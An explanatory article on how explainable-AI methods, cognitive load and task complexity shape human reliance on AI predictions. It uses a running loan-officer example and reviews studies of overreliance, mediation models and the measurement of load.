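# How explainable AI, cognitive load and task complexity shape human reliance on AI predictions

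## What do hybrid intelligence, explainable AI, cognitive load and reliance mean?

In hybrid intelligence, a person and an AI system work on the same task, with the aim of doing better together than either would alone. Often the AI system provides a prediction and the person makes the decision. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that show the person why or how the system reached its output. Reading an explanation takes mental effort and may also save some, which may in turn affect whether the person accepts the prediction. Researchers have built conceptual models that link four main factors: whether an explanation is available, how complex the task is, the person's cognitive load or effort, and the person's reliance on the prediction. In such a model, load can be a mediator (a variable that carries the effect of one thing to another) and complexity a moderator (a variable that changes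 the size or direction of an effect).

For example, a loan officer is reviewing an application from a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. This applicant comes from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the bank's model, trained on past loans, estimates a 42% chance of repayment. Because this is below the bank's 50% threshold, the officer's screen shows the prediction "will not repay". Some versions of the screen also show an explanation of the prediction. With or without one, the officer decides whether to grant the loan.

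### Combined work or joint judgement

In this set-up, a person receives advice from an AI system, then accepts or adjusts it. Schemmer (2023), in *From Competition to Complementarity*, calls this AI-assisted decision-making and describes it as the most common form of human-AI collaboration. Whether it also counts as hybrid intelligence depends on the definition.

The standard definition comes from Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*. They require that the person and the machine pursue complex goals collectively, that they reach better results than either could alone, and that both keep improving by learning from each other. The loan desk meets the first condition and is meant to meet the second. It may well fail the third, since the model learns nothing from the officer unless the bank retrains it on the officer's decisions. *Conceptualization and Framework of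 Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) points out that requiring mutual learning would exclude most systems that combine human and machine intelligence, including Teachable Machine, a tool with which a user trains a classifier without learning anything new. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) nevertheless still calls the 2019 definition the established one. A rival definition by Akata and colleagues, quoted in *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), leaves out mutual learning and stresses that the machine should augment human intellect instead of replacing it. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), some authors group hybrid intelligence with "symbiotic intelligence", while others warn readers not to confuse the two.

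Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "hybrid" more strictly. They use it only when the machine's representations partly make up the person's own judgement, and call every other case complementary. A case is complementary if the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay could not have done so, which makes that pair hybrid. They class a judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the facts of the case as complementary, and the loan officer looks much more like the judge than the surgeon.

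But Baum and Laux allow for degrees of hybridity, and one of their own cases complicates that conclusion. They describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to resemble a warning system's predictions after long use. Similarly, an officer who has read the model's explanations for five years could come to see every file as a question of account balances. Explanations could plausibly lead to this kind of hybridity because they show the officer how the model weighs a case as well as what it predicts.

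For questions about load and reliance, it is enough to define hybrid intelligence broadly, as people and AI working together on one task with the aim of a better result. This definition covers the officer both on the first day and after five years, and it doesn't assume that the result is actually better.

### What the officer might see

A *feature attribution* gives each fact in the file a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes these numbers as the degree to which each feature supports or opposes an outcome. The best-known method is SHAP. It starts from the model's average score, brings in the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each one shifts the score, and averages those shifts over every order in which the features could come in. If the average score is 65%, the officer might read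 that the account balance took off 20 points, income took off 6 and age added 3. The contributions sum to the prediction:

0.65 − 0.20 − 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.42

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a nearby case that would have received a different prediction. Wachter and colleagues introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), also using a loan as their example. The bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered the loan at £45,000. Günther and colleagues' counterfactual for the applicant on the officer's screen is that a balance of $14,000 would have led to approval. This is more practical than a reason alone because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) observes, an applicant who hears only that a credit score was too low still does not know what to do next. For the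 officer, the same explanation shows what the prediction depends on and how close the case is to the approval threshold.

With an *example-based explanation* the officer sees other applicants: people with similar files who received the same prediction, perhaps, or the past loans that most influenced the model in this case. A *rule-based explanation* is an if-then statement, such as "if the balance is under $5,000 and the applicant is under 35, then will not repay". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the condition that such a rule A has to meet:

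P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) ) ≥ τ

Here f is the model, x is the applicant on the screen and z is any applicant who fits the rule. With τ at 0.95, at least 95% of the applicants who fit the rule get the same prediction as x. The formula doesn't include whether anyone repaid, so a rule can describe the model almost perfectly even when the model is wrong about the applicant. The same is true of the other kinds of explanation.

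All of these explanations are *local* because they concern one applicant. A *global explanation* describes the model as a whole, for instance by ranking the features by overall importance, and is the same for every applicant. Papers differ in how they classify examples of similar cases. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, sorts explanations by the question they answer (why, why not, how to get another result, what else is similar, how the model works) and classes such examples as global. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* groups case-based explanations with those about single instances. A reader comparing studies therefore has to check what participants saw on the screen.

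An accurate explanation can also mislead. Günther and colleagues imagine the refused applicant saving $5,000 a year for two years to reach the $14,000. This plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being 34 by then would make no difference. The applicant may also assume that the bank would require about the same of similar people. These assumptions may all hold for a simple model, but any of them can fail for a random forest, a common type of model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and nothing in the counterfactual shows this. An officer who applies the explanation to other applications can be misled in the same way.

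### Available, shown, used

An explanation is available if the bank offers one with the prediction. The bank also chooses the explanation's type and its format, such as whether an attribution appears as a bar chart or as a sentence. Use depends on the officer, who may study the explanation, glance at it or never open it.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the algorithm that does the explaining from its output, which it calls the *explanans*, and both from *interpretation*, the step in which a human reader gives the output a meaning. Interpretation depends on what the reader already believes about the model. So when an experimenter gives an explanation to only one of two groups of officers, comparing the groups measures the effect of having the explanation available. The group that received it includes officers who worked through the explanation, officers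 who ignored it, and possibly some who were reassured just by seeing a chart.

### Cognitive load and cognitive effort

Working memory is where people briefly hold and use a small amount of information for the task at hand. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven items, plus or minus two. What counts as an item depends on experience, because people learn to group facts into chunks. A new loan officer may have to hold an applicant's income, rent and two other debts as four separate items, while an experienced colleague sees one familiar pattern and has capacity left for other information.

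Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory. The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s out of research on how learners solve problems, and the theory came to distinguish three kinds of load:

- *Intrinsic load* comes from the material itself. At the loan desk it comes from the facts that the officer has to weigh against one another: a thin balance matters less with a secure job, and more with a second loan.
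- *Extraneous load* comes from the way the material is presented. A chart that labels the account balance "V7" adds to it, and so does one that opens in a separate window, because the officer must remember the file while looking at the chart.
- *Germane load* is the work that goes into building lasting knowledge, such as a feel for which combinations of facts tend to end in default.

Sweller and colleagues later revised the scheme so that total load consists of only intrinsic and extraneous load, and "germane" refers to the share of working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic part. On that view, adding up three separate scores counts some of the work twice. The theory also developed around teaching, where the goal is for people to learn. A loan officer has to make a decision and may learn nothing, so germane load applies less well to that work than the other two types do.

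An explanation could plausibly affect any of them. It gives the officer more to read and reconcile with the file, but it may also highlight the two facts that matter, so the officer doesn't have to search for them. We cannot tell from definitions which effect is larger.

Cognitive effort is the mental work that a person chooses to put in. Herm defines mental effort as the sum of the cognitive processing a person does and treats it as a sign of perceived load. This is reasonable when people try about as hard as the task requires, but they do not always do so. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people weigh the likely benefit of mental effort against its perceived burden. For example, an officer handling a complicated file late on a Friday may look at the prediction and click "refuse" within four seconds, putting in almost no effort even though the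 task demands a lot.

A report of low effort is therefore ambiguous. The explanation may have made the case easier to think through, or the officer may have stopped thinking and followed the prediction. The first would count in the explanation's favour and the second against it, but many studies depend on rating scales that may not distinguish the two.

### Complexity and difficulty

Task complexity is a property of the task. It depends on how many cues and steps the task has and how far one cue changes the meaning of another. For example, the file of a self-employed applicant with three sources of income, a guarantor and a loan abroad is more complex than that of a salaried applicant with one account, whoever reads it. Task difficulty is how hard a given person finds the task, so an officer who handles self-employed applicants every day may find the complex file easy.

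Authors often use "complexity" and "difficulty" interchangeably, and Raees and Papangelis move from one to the other under a single heading. The difference matters for research design because an experimenter can set complexity in advance by adding cues to the file, but has to measure difficulty by asking people or watching how they perform. An explanation may make a file less difficult without changing its complexity. Stakes are separate from both, since a very large loan can come with a very simple file.

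### Reliance, trust and the four outcomes

Reliance means acting on the AI's prediction, which is behaviour an observer can record. Trust is an attitude towards the whole system and builds up over time. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) criticise the many studies that use the words interchangeably. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also influence the decision. For example, an officer rushing to clear forty files may follow a model they don't trust, while another may trust the model but overrule it because of something in an applicant's file.

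A prediction can be right or wrong and the officer can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Schoeffer and colleagues name them by adherence and overriding, and Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use slightly different names for the same four. In the loan case, where the prediction is "will not repay", they look like this:

| Prediction | Officer | Result | Schoeffer and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues | Common name |
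|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts, refuses the loan | Bank avoids a default | Correct adherence | Correct adherence | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Rejects, grants the loan | Borrower defaults | Wrong overriding | Detrimental overriding | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Accepts, refuses the loan | Bank loses a good customer | Wrong adherence | Detrimental adherence | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Rejects, grants the loan | Borrower repays | Correct overriding | Corrective overriding | Appropriate reliance |

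The table assumes a decision with only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer always yields the right one. If the officer had to choose an interest rate, they could reject a bad figure and pick a worse one. The table also requires knowing the correct answer. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, which is a good reason for experimenters to use old loans whose outcomes are known.

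The officer's acceptance rate is a poor measure of how good the decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten decisions and an AI system that is right in seven of them. Accepting every prediction gives 70% correct decisions, and rejecting every prediction gives 30%. An officer who accepts seven predictions and rejects three, an acceptance rate of 70%, could get all ten decisions right by rejecting the three errors, or only four right by accepting the errors and rejecting three correct predictions.

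Complementarity means that the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Mishra and colleagues use this strict definition, while Schoeffer and colleagues' main definition requires only that the person and the AI together outperform the AI alone. Suppose the officer accepts all seven correct predictions and catches two of the three errors. The officer then gets nine of the ten decisions right, compared with the AI's seven, despite one instance of overreliance. This meets the looser definition, but if the officer would have got all ten right alone, it does not meet the strict one.

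Appropriate reliance also has a looser and a stricter definition. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues start from the requirement that people rely on correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis cite a stricter definition, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An officer who accepts every prediction during a week when the model happens to be always right meets the first definition but hasn't shown the ability that the second requires.

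Accepting a prediction also doesn't prove that it influenced the decision. The officer who refuses the loan may have followed the prediction, or may have decided to refuse before looking at it. When the file and the prediction appear together, researchers cannot tell from the final decision which happened. Some experimenters therefore ask for the officer's own judgement before showing the prediction, which allows finer measures of reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues see drawbacks in this approach, because many real decisions include no such first step and people who have committed themselves to an answer may stick to it.

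## Which relationships does the conceptual model posit?

Researchers usually draw the factors in a conceptual model as boxes with arrows between them. An arrow means that a change in one factor changes another, and a plus or minus sign shows whether the second factor rises or falls when the first one rises. For example, a plus sign on the arrow from complexity to cognitive load means that a more complex loan file puts more load on the officer.

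The signs of the arrows depend on which kind of reliance is in the last box. Anything that makes the officer accept more predictions, both right and wrong, raises overreliance and lowers underreliance, so a plus sign next to "reliance" is ambiguous. The outcome in the table below is overreliance, which is the share of the AI's wrong predictions that the officer accepts. The letters in brackets stand for the same arrows in the later equations.

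| Arrow | Expected sign | Reason | Reason to expect the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation available → load (a1) | + in a simple task | The officer could have decided from the file alone and now has a chart to read too | The chart points to the facts that matter, so the officer searches less |
| Task complexity → load (a2) | + | The officer has more cues and steps to hold in mind at once | An officer who finds the file overwhelming may drop most of the cues and report little effort |
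| Complexity as moderator of explanation → load (a3) | − | The longer the file, the more searching an explanation saves | The explanation of a complex case may itself be long, and the officer has little capacity left for it |
| Load → overreliance (b) | + | An officer with little capacity left checks less and takes the prediction as it stands | The load may come from checking, which catches errors, or an overloaded officer may ignore the AI altogether |
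| Explanation available → overreliance, bypassing load (c′) | + | A prediction that comes with reasons looks competent | A bad reason exposes a bad prediction |
| Overreliance → decision quality | − | Every error that the officer accepts is a wrong decision | People who accept more errors often accept more right predictions too, which can outweigh the loss |

The arrow from complexity to load is the easiest to defend, because it follows almost directly from what the two terms mean. The arrow from load to overreliance is much less certain. Its plus sign is based on the assumption that load makes people check less. This assumption is supported by the theory that people weigh mental effort against its benefits, and accept a prediction when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. But if the officer's load is high because they are comparing the prediction with three years of payslips,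 more load goes with fewer accepted errors. A researcher who asks participants only how hard they worked could therefore find either a positive or a negative relationship, depending on what the participants were working on.

The last row needs a qualification, because overreliance is certain to lower decision quality only when the acceptance of right predictions stays the same. In the earlier example, seven of the ten predictions are right. An officer who accepts four of the right ones and one of the wrong ones makes six correct decisions. If the officer accepted all ten, overreliance would triple, but the number of correct decisions would rise to seven.

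The direct path (c′) covers any effect an explanation might have on reliance other than through cognitive load. *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect a positive effect on reliance. People sometimes take an explanation as a general sign of competence, and psychologists have found that listeners tend to agree with other people's explanations even when these are wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues (2026), however, suggest that local explanations may help people notice inaccurate outputs. For example, if the chart shows that the model took off 15 points for a second mortgage, but the applicant rents, the officer has a good reason to overrule the model.

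The signs of the relationships may also differ between correct and incorrect predictions. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiment, reports that counterfactual explanations increased reliance and reduced cognitive load when the AI's predictions were correct, even though participants found them harder to understand. These two group differences fit a negative effect of load on acceptance of correct predictions, but they fit equally well if the explanations persuaded people directly and the lower load did not affect their decisions.

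### The arrows in published models

In *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Decision Task Complexity on Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Sultana and Nemati (2020) treat explanations and task complexity as the two causes in one model. They take their definition of complexity from Campbell (1988), who listed the number of outcomes a person wants, the conflicts among those outcomes, the number of paths to them, and uncertainty. This definition is broader than a count of cues, so even a two-line loan application can be complex if the bank wants both growth and low risk. Sultana and Nemati argue that decision-makers need to understand the algorithm more when the task is complicated and unstructured, which is a reason to expect complexity to act as a moderator. They also connect complexity to mental workload and trust.

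*Impact of Explainable AI and Task Complexity on Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Sultana and Nemati, 2021) describes a causal model built on theories of information overload and algorithmic transparency. The two theories could easily have opposite implications for a loan officer. Transparency lets the officer see into the AI model, but overload sets in when there is more information than the officer can process.

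Their outcome, however, is *perceived human-machine symbiosis*, the decision-maker's impression of how well person and machine combine their strengths. This leaves out the arrows from load to reliance and from reliance to decision quality. An officer can feel that the partnership is working well while accepting every error the model makes. They planned a randomised 2×2 experiment as a test, with two factors at two levels each and four groups of participants. With a measure of load added, this design could estimate the first three arrows in the table.

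Schemmer and colleagues intend their 2022 model, whose outcome is reliance, to help in designing safe hybrid intelligence systems. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. They measure it by *negative consultations*, in which a person gives the right answer, sees wrong advice from the AI, and switches to it. This measure is narrower than overreliance because it leaves out people whose first answer was wrong.

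The model has two mediators: trust and the person's *mental model*, meaning their picture of how the AI works and where it goes wrong. Explanations should raise trust, which should raise automation bias. They should also improve the mental model, which should lower automation bias. Because these effects oppose each other, the researchers predict that explanations will affect automation bias overall, but they don't predict in which direction. The model includes neither cognitive load nor task complexity, and its two paths split up the single arrow in the table that bypasses load.

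In their small pilot study, 41 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. When the AI was wrong, negative consultations made up 17% of cases with explanations and 11% without (p = 0.19). Trust hardly differed. Contrary to the prediction, participants with explanations reported a slightly worse mental model, 4.73 against 5.10 on a seven-point scale. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that the main study would need at least 257 people in each group. Their comment that the results "indicate that explanations of AI increase automation bias" is too strong for this evidence.

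*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a more recent theoretical model that also centres on trust. In this model, users process cues from a system and its explanations to form perceptions of the system. These perceptions lead to attitudes such as trust, and the attitudes lead to reliance. Personality, prior beliefs about machines and expertise can matter at every stage, and trust is not the only attitude that affects behaviour. The paper offers propositions for others to test but reports no experiment.

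Literature reviews also contain diagrams with boxes, but their main use is to sort studies. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, reviewed experiments on people working with explained predictions, and Schemmer later reprinted the review as a chapter of the thesis *From Competition to Complementarity*. The review covers 29 articles with 93 experimental conditions. It groups these conditions under four headings:

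- *Collaboration*, such as whether people give their own answer before they see the AI's.
- *Task*, such as whether the data are text, images or tables.
- *AI*, including the type of explanation.
- *Human*, meaning the characteristics of the person who decides.

This review covers the two ends of the chain, explanations and decision quality. Explained advice led to better performance than unexplained advice in 46 of the 72 experiments that reported both. Of the 53 experiments that gave enough information to check for complementarity, 16 achieved it, and all 16 came from two articles. Explained advice did better than unexplained advice in only five of those 16. These counts give small and large experiments the same weight, so they cannot show how big the effect is.

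The reviewers say much less about the middle of the chain. They mention cognitive load as something that some conditions affected, but draw no arrow from it to reliance. They found that, in studying tasks, experimenters had concentrated on the type of data and on how the skills of people and AI differ. Neither is complexity in the sense of cues and steps, although the type of data may well affect that complexity.

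Reinhard, Li and Peters (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, come closest to the full chain. With a fourth author, Leimeister, they reviewed 107 experiments from information systems and human-computer interaction, and arranged the findings in four stages:

1. The *stimulus* is the explanation, with its type and its format.
2. The *organism* is what happens in the user's mind. It includes how good and clear the explanation seems, and then how the user sees the whole system: trust, understanding, transparency, cognitive load and so on.
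3. The *response* is what the user does, such as accepting advice or detecting an error.
4. The *consequences* are results such as accuracy and time taken.

The first three stages come from a psychological framework that Mehrabian and Russell presented in 1974. Other authors soon added consequences as a fourth stage. In this model, an explanation can change cognitive load, load can change reliance, and reliance can change decision quality. User and task characteristics act as moderators. But the model puts load in the same box as trust, confidence, fairness and several other perceptions, with a single arrow from that box to the response. It therefore doesn't specify whether load raises or lowers reliance, or whether load affects reliance at all once trust is taken into account.

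The reviewed experiments also leave unclear which relationships are positive and which are negative. Reinhard and colleagues report that most experiments found that explanations helped get people to accept advice, while some found no clear trend. One found only an indirect effect on acceptance, through how good the justification seemed. Adding information to make a system more transparent could leave users feeling overloaded, and in one experiment a high information load kept people from spotting the model's errors even though they could predict its behaviour. The synthesis is qualitative, so it does not estimate the strength of any relationship.

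Reinhard and colleagues call the role of task context "rather neglected". An earlier experiment they mention included task complexity as a mediator, but their own framework treats the task as a moderator. An explanation can make a file less difficult but not less complex, so complexity has to be a moderator, while perceived difficulty could be a mediator.

A still larger review suggests that researchers have studied the parts of the model but rarely connected them. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a preregistered review, searched 26,290 records and included 229 full texts. Its preliminary results group the experiments' outcomes into four clusters: trust and reliance, performance, information processing and workload, and attitudes such as confidence. Load and reliance, which arrow b connects, are in different clusters. According to the review,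 the evidence is too fragmented to determine whether explanations work in general.

Herz and Klesel (2026), in *Theorizing Explanations*, examined 44 information systems studies and found that they draw mostly on psychological and cognitive theories. One example is *cognitive fit theory*, the idea that people do better when the format of information matches the task. This is another reason complexity might change the effect of an explanation. A ranked bar chart could suit a file with one decisive fact but be of little use for a file in which five facts interact.

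### Mediation and moderation in equations

Two equations can express all the arrows except the last one, from reliance to decision quality:

load = a0 + a1X + a2W + a3XW

reliance = b0 + c′X + bM

The symbols have these meanings:

- X is 1 if an explanation is available and 0 if not.
- W is 1 if the task is complex and 0 if it is simple.
- M is load, the result of the first equation.
- a0 is the load of a simple task without an explanation.
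- a1 is the change in load that an explanation brings in a simple task.
- a2 is the change in load that complexity brings when there is no explanation.
- a3 is the difference that complexity makes to the effect of the explanation on load.
- b0 is the starting level of reliance, with no explanation and a load of zero.
- b is the change in reliance for each extra point of load.
- c′ is the change in reliance that an explanation brings when load stays the same.

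When researchers fit these equations to data, they add an error term to each for differences that the equation doesn't explain.

To find how much an explanation changes load, subtract load at X = 0 from load at X = 1:

(a0 + a1 + a2W + a3W) − (a0 + a2W) = a1 + a3W

Each point of load changes reliance by b, so the *indirect effect*, the part of the explanation's effect that runs through load, is:

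(a1 + a3W)b

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, c′ + (a1 + a3W)b. Load is a mediator when the indirect effect is nonzero, and complexity moderates the mediation when a3 and b are both nonzero. If b is zero, an explanation can make the work much easier without changing reliance. *Beyond the Black Box*, a mathematical model of limited attention, includes a similar case in which a low level of explainability reduces the decision-maker's burden but does not change reliance.

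In this example with invented numbers, officers rate their load from 1 to 7, and reliance is the share of wrong predictions they accept. Let a0 = 3, a1 = 0.5, a2 = 2, a3 = −1.5, b0 = 0.10 and b = 0.08, and let the direct effect c′ be zero for now.

| File (invented numbers) | Explanation | Load | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No | 3.0 | 34% |
| Simple | Yes | 3.5 | 38% |
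| Complex | No | 5.0 | 50% |
| Complex | Yes | 4.0 | 42% |

In a simple file, the explanation adds half a point of load because the officer has more to read. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points more overreliance. In a complex file, the explanation lowers load by a full point because it saves the officer a search. The indirect effect is (0.5 − 1.5) × 0.08 = −0.08, or 8 percentage points less overreliance. Officers with a complex file and an explanation still accept more errors than officers with a simple file and no explanation, because the explanation removes only part of the load that complexity added.

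The equations assume that a point of load has the same effect whatever the task, and that complexity affects reliance only through load. These simplifications can mislead. For example, officers may also rely on the AI in complex cases because they doubt their own judgement. Load and overreliance would then rise together even if load had no influence on the decision, and the estimate of b would be too large. Researchers can deal with this by adding W to the second equation.

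A harder problem is that an experimenter can assign explanations at random but cannot assign load in the same way. New officers may feel more load than experienced ones and also accept more errors because they know less about lending. Then b would be positive even if load itself had no effect. This problem is serious in this literature because the preregistered review of 229 texts found that researchers rarely investigate psychological confounders, the personal traits that could influence both variables an arrow connects.

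### How opposed effects can cancel out

Suppose that two thirds of the bank's files are simple and one third are complex. With the invented numbers above, officers accept an average of 39.3% of the wrong predictions, with or without explanations, because the rise of 4 points in the simple files offsets the fall of 8 points in the complex ones. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that explanations have no effect in either kind of file.

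With equal numbers of simple and complex files, the average effect is a fall of 2 points, from 42% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, an experimenter would need about 9,500 independent decisions on wrong predictions in each group. The effect differs by 12 points between simple and complex files, and about 520 decisions in each of the four cells would be enough to detect that difference. An experiment that deliberately varies complexity can therefore detect this difference with roughly a ninth of the data needed to detect the average effect.

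Effects can also cancel within one kind of task. In the simple files, load raises overreliance by 4 points. If the explanation also directly helps officers spot errors, so that c′ = −0.04, the total effect is zero. Varying the complexity of the files would then reveal that the explanation affects overreliance, but researchers would have to measure load or another mediator to find out how.

Opposed paths also appear in real data, though with mediators other than cognitive load. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All of them received advice from an AI, and 102 also saw SHAP explanations, which the researchers kept short to avoid overload. The AI was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of the input data until it was wrong half the time. Afterwards, participants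 rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they held it for the outcome.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. The researchers then traced three paths from perceived transparency to negative consultations, the switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one:

- The direct path was −0.255, so at the same level of trust and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent followed fewer wrong recommendations.
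- The path through trust in the AI's competence was 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211.
- The path through responsibility was 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217. People who held the AI responsible for the outcome were more likely to follow it into an error.

The three sum to +0.173, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent were *more* likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The total for switches from wrong to right was almost identical, at +0.174, which suggests that these people simply switched more often in both directions.

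The negative direct path is the weakest part of this result. The experimenters assigned only the explanations at random, and the ratings of transparency, competence and responsibility come from the same survey after the task. Transparency and trust were highly correlated (0.774), so their effects are hard to separate. Perceived transparency had a small positive correlation with negative consultations, and the relationship became negative only after adjustment for trust and responsibility. Comparing the group that saw explanations with the group that didn't avoids this problem, but the correlation between having an explanation and negative consultations was 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

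## Do explanations lower or raise cognitive load?

A feature-attribution chart can save a loan officer some searching through a file while also giving them more to read. Which effect is larger depends partly on how the officer uses the chart. An officer who uses it as a guide can skip the facts it ranks lowest, but one who checks the chart's claims has to assess both the file and the chart.

According to cognitive fit theory, the form of an explanation should also affect cognitive load. The information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed the theory in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables kept producing conflicting results. Graphs suit questions about patterns, such as whether sales are rising, while tables suit questions about exact values. When the format doesn't match the question, readers have to convert the information before they can use it, which takes up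 working memory and leads to mistakes.

Suppose the officer wants to know how close the applicant came to approval. A counterfactual explanation shows this directly by giving a balance that would have been enough, $14,000. A feature-attribution chart shows that the balance took 20 points off the score, but the officer would have to guess how many of those points another $2,000 would win back. If the officer instead wants to know which facts counted most against the applicant, the chart shows this at a glance, while the counterfactual omits most of that information. According to this theory, how demanding an explanation is depends on the question the officer needs to answer, so an experimenter could reverse the ranking of the two types by changing the question.

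### How researchers measure load

Many experimenters measure cognitive load by asking a single question after the task. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate their mental effort on a scale that the education researcher Fred Paas introduced in 1992, from 1 ("very, very low mental effort") to 9 ("very, very high mental effort"). Others ask how difficult the task was. The answers can differ, since an officer who gives up on a hard file could truthfully report high difficulty and low effort.

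The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, has six questions, covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Because demand and effort have separate questions, the answers can show one rising while the other falls. Researchers lose this distinction when they average the answers into one score or use only some of the questions.

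| Measure | Demand or invested effort? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of mental effort | Effort, as the person perceives it | Whether the effort went into the file, the explanation or checking the AI |
| Rating of difficulty | Demand, as this person experienced it | Whether the person tried |
| NASA-TLX | Both, if researchers keep the answers separate | Changes during the task, because people answer afterwards |
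| Response time | Either | Why an answer was slow (confusion or care) or fast (ease or skipping) |
| Pupil size, eye movements, brain activity | Mostly effort | What caused the signal, since light and stress also change pupil size |

Physiological measures need equipment and a controlled setting. The online experiments described below do not use them, but other researchers have recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG) while people worked with AI explanations.

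### Medical students reading X-rays

Herm carried out an early test that compared several types of explanation. A literature search had turned up only 17 relevant publications, 12 of which discussed cognitive load without measuring it. Herm recruited 271 prospective physicians, all medical students, and analysed the answers of 246. Each student judged six chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, one without an explanation and one with each of five types:

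- *How*: a global explanation.
- *How-To*: a counterfactual.
- *What-Else*: similar X-rays.
- *Why*: the area of the image that mattered for the result.
- *Why-Not*: the reason the model did not reach the other result.

After each X-ray, the students rated their mental effort from 1 to 7. Herm drew the explanations in a plain style without colour, so that the results would not depend on any one software package. The students did not learn how accurate the model was.

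| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 s | −0.34 |
| How | 5 | 55% | 52 s | −0.15 |
| How-To | 5 | 65% | 50 s | −0.11 |
| What-Else | 4 | 68% | 60 s | −0.08 |
| Why-Not | 3 | 81% | 39 s | 0.23 |
| Why | 2 | 87% | 35 s | 0.34 |

Herm had four hypotheses and accepted all of them, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

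**Every type of explanation reduces mental effort compared with no explanation (H1).** This result is solid. All five comparisons were highly significant. Herm used a test meant for separate groups even though the same students gave all the ratings, but the differences are so large that a more suitable test would probably give the same result.

Hypothesis H2 is that each type of explanation requires a different amount of effort. The test shows only that some types differ, not that they all differ from one another. How and How-To explanations have the same median.

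**H3: Less effort goes with better performance.** Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 (p = 0.024). These figures match a calculation in which the 1,476 answers would have been reduced to seven averages, one for each level of the effort scale. Averaging removes most of the variation between students, so the correlation is a poor guide to how well effort predicts any one answer. Answers with "extremely low" effort were not the most accurate, and Herm suggests that students may have become careless when the task felt too easy.

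**H4: Less effort goes with faster answers.** Rated effort and answer time had a correlation of 0.45, so each is only a rough guide to the other. For example, students rated similar examples as less effortful than counterfactuals but took 10 seconds longer with the similar examples.

Students without an explanation did no better than guessing between the two possible answers. They probably didn't know where to look, and a highlighted area can then save a lot of searching. But students who saw the highlighted area may also have worked out the model's answer from it and copied that answer. Both would reduce effort and, with a model that was right on 96% of its validation images, raise accuracy. Herm did not measure reliance, and warns that the simplest explanations may encourage overreliance.

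The same problem affects *mental efficiency*, a score that combines performance, time and effort. Paas and the education researcher Jeroen van Merriënboer devised the original version in 1993 to compare teaching materials. Herm's version multiplies performance by speed and then subtracts effort:

efficiency = (performance × speed − effort) / √2

The averages in the table are consistent with all three quantities running from 0 to 1. Take a student who answers correctly (performance = 1) and fairly quickly (speed = 0.75), and who rates the effort as 2 out of 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, that rating becomes (2 − 1)/6 = 0.17. The student's efficiency is:

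(1 × 0.75 − 0.17) / √2 = 0.41

A student who copies a correct answer without looking at the lungs would score higher than one who reaches it by careful checking. This is a serious drawback when the AI can be wrong and the person is there to catch its mistakes, though it may be acceptable when the material is always right, as a textbook is meant to be.

### Loan applications and breast scans

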